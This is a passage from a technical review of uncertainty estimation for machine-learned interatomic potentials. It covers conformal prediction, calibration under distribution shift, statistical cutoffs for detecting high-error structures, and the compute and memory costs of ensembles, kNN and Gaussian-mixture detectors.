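The threshold rule is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. Conformal prediction can also turn a unitless score, such as a distance, into an error bar. Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, did this with distances between embeddings. The basic procedure has four steps:

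1. Set aside n calibration structures with known energies.
2. For each one, divide the size of the prediction error by the distance d to the training data.
3. Sort these ratios and let q be the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. For a new structure at distance d, report the predicted energy plus or minus q × d.

With 99 calibration structures and an α of 10%, q is the 90th smallest ratio. If q is 4 kcal/mol per unit of distance, a new structure at distance 0.5 gets an interval of ±2 kcal/mol. If the new structure and the calibration structures are exchangeable, the interval contains the true energy with at least 90% probability, and with at most 91% if the ratios are also distinct. The guarantee holds even if distance is a poor guide to error, but the intervals will then be wider than necessary for many structures.

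Hu and colleagues measured coverage close to the target on familiar data. They then tested the method on fluorine, an element the network had not seen. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the true values contained only 26%, because the ratio of error to distance exceeded q for the other 74%. The distances may well have been larger for fluorine, but the errors had grown even more.

The guarantee depends on the new structure coming from the same distribution as the calibration set. An OOD input by definition does not, so the guarantee does not apply to the inputs users worry about most. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review, gives the same warning.

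The false-alarm guarantee is more robust than the guarantee for error bars because it covers only familiar inputs, and the scores of familiar molecules don't change when fluorine compounds appear. It fails when the familiar data drift or when the calibration data were never representative.

Standard conformal prediction multiplies every uncertainty by the same constant, so it does not change a detector's ranking of inputs. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) demonstrated this on lithium chloride in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, where the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and force error was 0.386 both before and after calibration.

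Conformal prediction does provide a threshold in useful units. Zaverkin and colleagues rescaled several kinds of uncertainty into eV/Å with it and used the rescaled values to decide when to stop a simulation. With α = 50%, the rescaled uncertainty often fell below the true error, so a simulation could reach unphysical structures before stopping. With α = 5%, it mostly matched or exceeded the largest errors. This worked on simulation snapshots of a metal-organic framework at 600 K even when the training and calibration data were just 50 randomly perturbed structures. The formal guarantee did not cover the shift from those structures to the snapshots, so the evidence is empirical and comes from one material.

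### Calibrating under shift

Error intervals can keep their coverage under some shifts. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* tested this on silicon by leaving all cracks and screw dislocations (line defects in which the crystal planes form a spiral) out of both training and calibration. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of the force errors. With a smaller potential, they covered 91 to 95% on two types of crack but only 77% on the dislocations. With a larger one, they covered 91 to 96% on all three. The intervals already widened in unfamiliar surroundings, which probably helped. The potentials were linear models, so neural networks may behave differently.

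Ho and colleagues replaced the single factor q with a small neural network that computes a different factor for each atom from its embedding. This raised the correlation on lithium chloride from 0.386 to 0.589. They also calibrated on catalyst surfaces without platinum and tested on surfaces doped with it. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, rose from 0.347 to 0.677.

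In a simulation, they then checked how often the frame with the highest score also had the worst prediction in a group of DFT-checked frames. Calibration raised the success rate from 30 to 70% for 12-picosecond windows and from 0 to 50% for 20-picosecond windows. With a check every four picoseconds, these windows hold about three and five frames, so random guessing would succeed about 33% and 20% of the time. The round percentages suggest there were only about six to ten windows of each length, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

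A learned factor can rank errors better and still make the intervals too narrow. In the silicon test, a learned factor lowered the larger potential's coverage of dislocations from 91% to 84%. Such a factor narrows the intervals for surroundings that the potential usually predicts well, and atoms near a dislocation can resemble those in ordinary crystal but have larger errors. Good correlation under shift, as Ho and colleagues found, therefore doesn't show that coverage is good.

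*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data had 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate on new in-distribution data, because the spread of the embeddings had changed. Correcting for a shift in the embeddings' mean did not help.

As an alternative, the paper sets the threshold on the live stream of inputs, which contains an unknown share π of novel ones. The program estimates an upper limit for π and flags at most α(1 − π) of the stream. Even if every flagged input were familiar, the false-alarm rate could not exceed α. But if 10% of inputs are novel and α is 5%, the program flags at most 4.5% of the stream, so it misses more than half of the novel inputs however good the score is.

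*ASAT* (2025) instead updates both the score and the threshold as human experts label incoming inputs. Its guarantee on false alarms assumes that the distribution of OOD inputs stays fixed. Active learning for potentials would break that assumption, because each round of retraining changes the structures that the next simulation generates.

### A cutoff from the distribution of errors

Annevelink and Viswanathan set their lower cutoff with a formula from statistics instead of an error tolerance. They assume that the errors in the x, y and z components of a force follow the same bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The length e of the error vector then follows the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, best known for describing the speeds of gas molecules:

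p(e) = √(2/π) (e²/σ³) exp(−e²/2σ²).

They fit σ and set the cutoff so that an error has probability 1 − 1/N of falling below it, where N is the number of points to be checked. If all N points follow the distribution, one of them exceeds the cutoff on average. The cutoff rises with N, from about 4.0σ for 1,000 points to about 5.5σ for a million. With 1,000 independent points, the chance of at least one false alarm is again 63%.

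In use, the errors are unknown, so Annevelink and Viswanathan fit a similar but more flexible distribution to the detector scores and again take the point at 1 − 1/N as the cutoff. They argue that this lets even poorly calibrated scores identify high-error points. The argument holds for a score that ranks points correctly but is ten times too small, because the cutoff is also ten times too small and selects the same points.

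Their tests support this only in part, because a cutoff can correct the scale of a score but not how it ranks structures. They started with a few structures of liquid lithium and repeatedly added others that scored above the cutoff. A score based on embedding distance ended with almost the same number of training structures as selection by true error, and an ensemble needed more than twice as many. But a third score, from a Gaussian process, soon stopped identifying any high-error points. On a harder set of lithium–magnesium mixtures, precision and recall were around 0.5 for all three scores.

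Using a single σ is another weakness, because some atoms are harder to predict than others. Suppose half of the atoms have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3. A single fit gives σ = 2.24 and a cutoff of 9 for 1,000 atoms. About 15 ordinary atoms would then exceed the cutoff instead of one, nearly all from the harder half.

### Training time, running time and memory

The largest difference in compute is between ensembles and the other two methods. An ensemble needs several networks, except in the lighter variants described earlier, while the kNN and Gaussian-mixture detectors need only one. Zhu and colleagues allowed each network up to five days on one GPU in their tests, so an ensemble of ten could take up to 50 GPU-days.

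Hu and colleagues used a million training structures and a large network that took about 11,000 GPU-hours to train. The count below uses those two figures and their larger embedding size, 155 entries. The other figures are assumptions: 50 atoms per structure, 40 million network weights, 0.1 seconds for the network to process a structure, a mixture with 50 full-covariance components, four bytes per number, and a GPU that performs 10¹³ operations per second.

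| | Ensemble of ten | kNN, exact search | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks (GPU-hours) | 110,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Preparing the detector (GPU-hours) | 0 | 28 | about 28, plus fitting |
| Time per simulation step (seconds) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Network weights (GB) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Additional stored data (GB) | 0 | 31 | 0.002 |

Training accounts for most of the ensemble's compute. The extra 99,000 GPU-hours could instead run almost a billion simulation steps at 0.4 seconds each, or several times as many with a single network. Active learning widens the gap because every round retrains all ten networks. The other two detectors also need new embeddings after each round, but collecting them takes only 28 GPU-hours.

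The kNN detector has to store and search 50 million atomic embeddings, which take up 31 GB. Keeping one average embedding per structure would reduce this to 0.6 GB, but could hide a single unusual atom. The Gaussian mixture needs only about 600,000 numbers.

A simulation can also run one network at every step to compute the forces and the other nine only at every tenth step, as a check. This cuts the average time per step from 1.0 to 0.19 seconds, less than the exact kNN search takes. Successive frames are so similar that the program would seldom miss much between checks. However, the simulation would lose the more accurate forces that come from averaging ten networks, and training would take just as much compute.

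Some single-network methods are slow. Ho and colleagues calibrated an uncertainty estimate based on the network's last layer. In their timings, a prediction took 0.018 seconds alone and 0.98 seconds with this estimate, about as much extra work as running 50 networks. Calibration added only 0.0002 seconds more. Memory can also be a limit. In the alloy benchmark, one program for computing extrapolation grades ran out of memory on a dataset of more than 100,000 structures.
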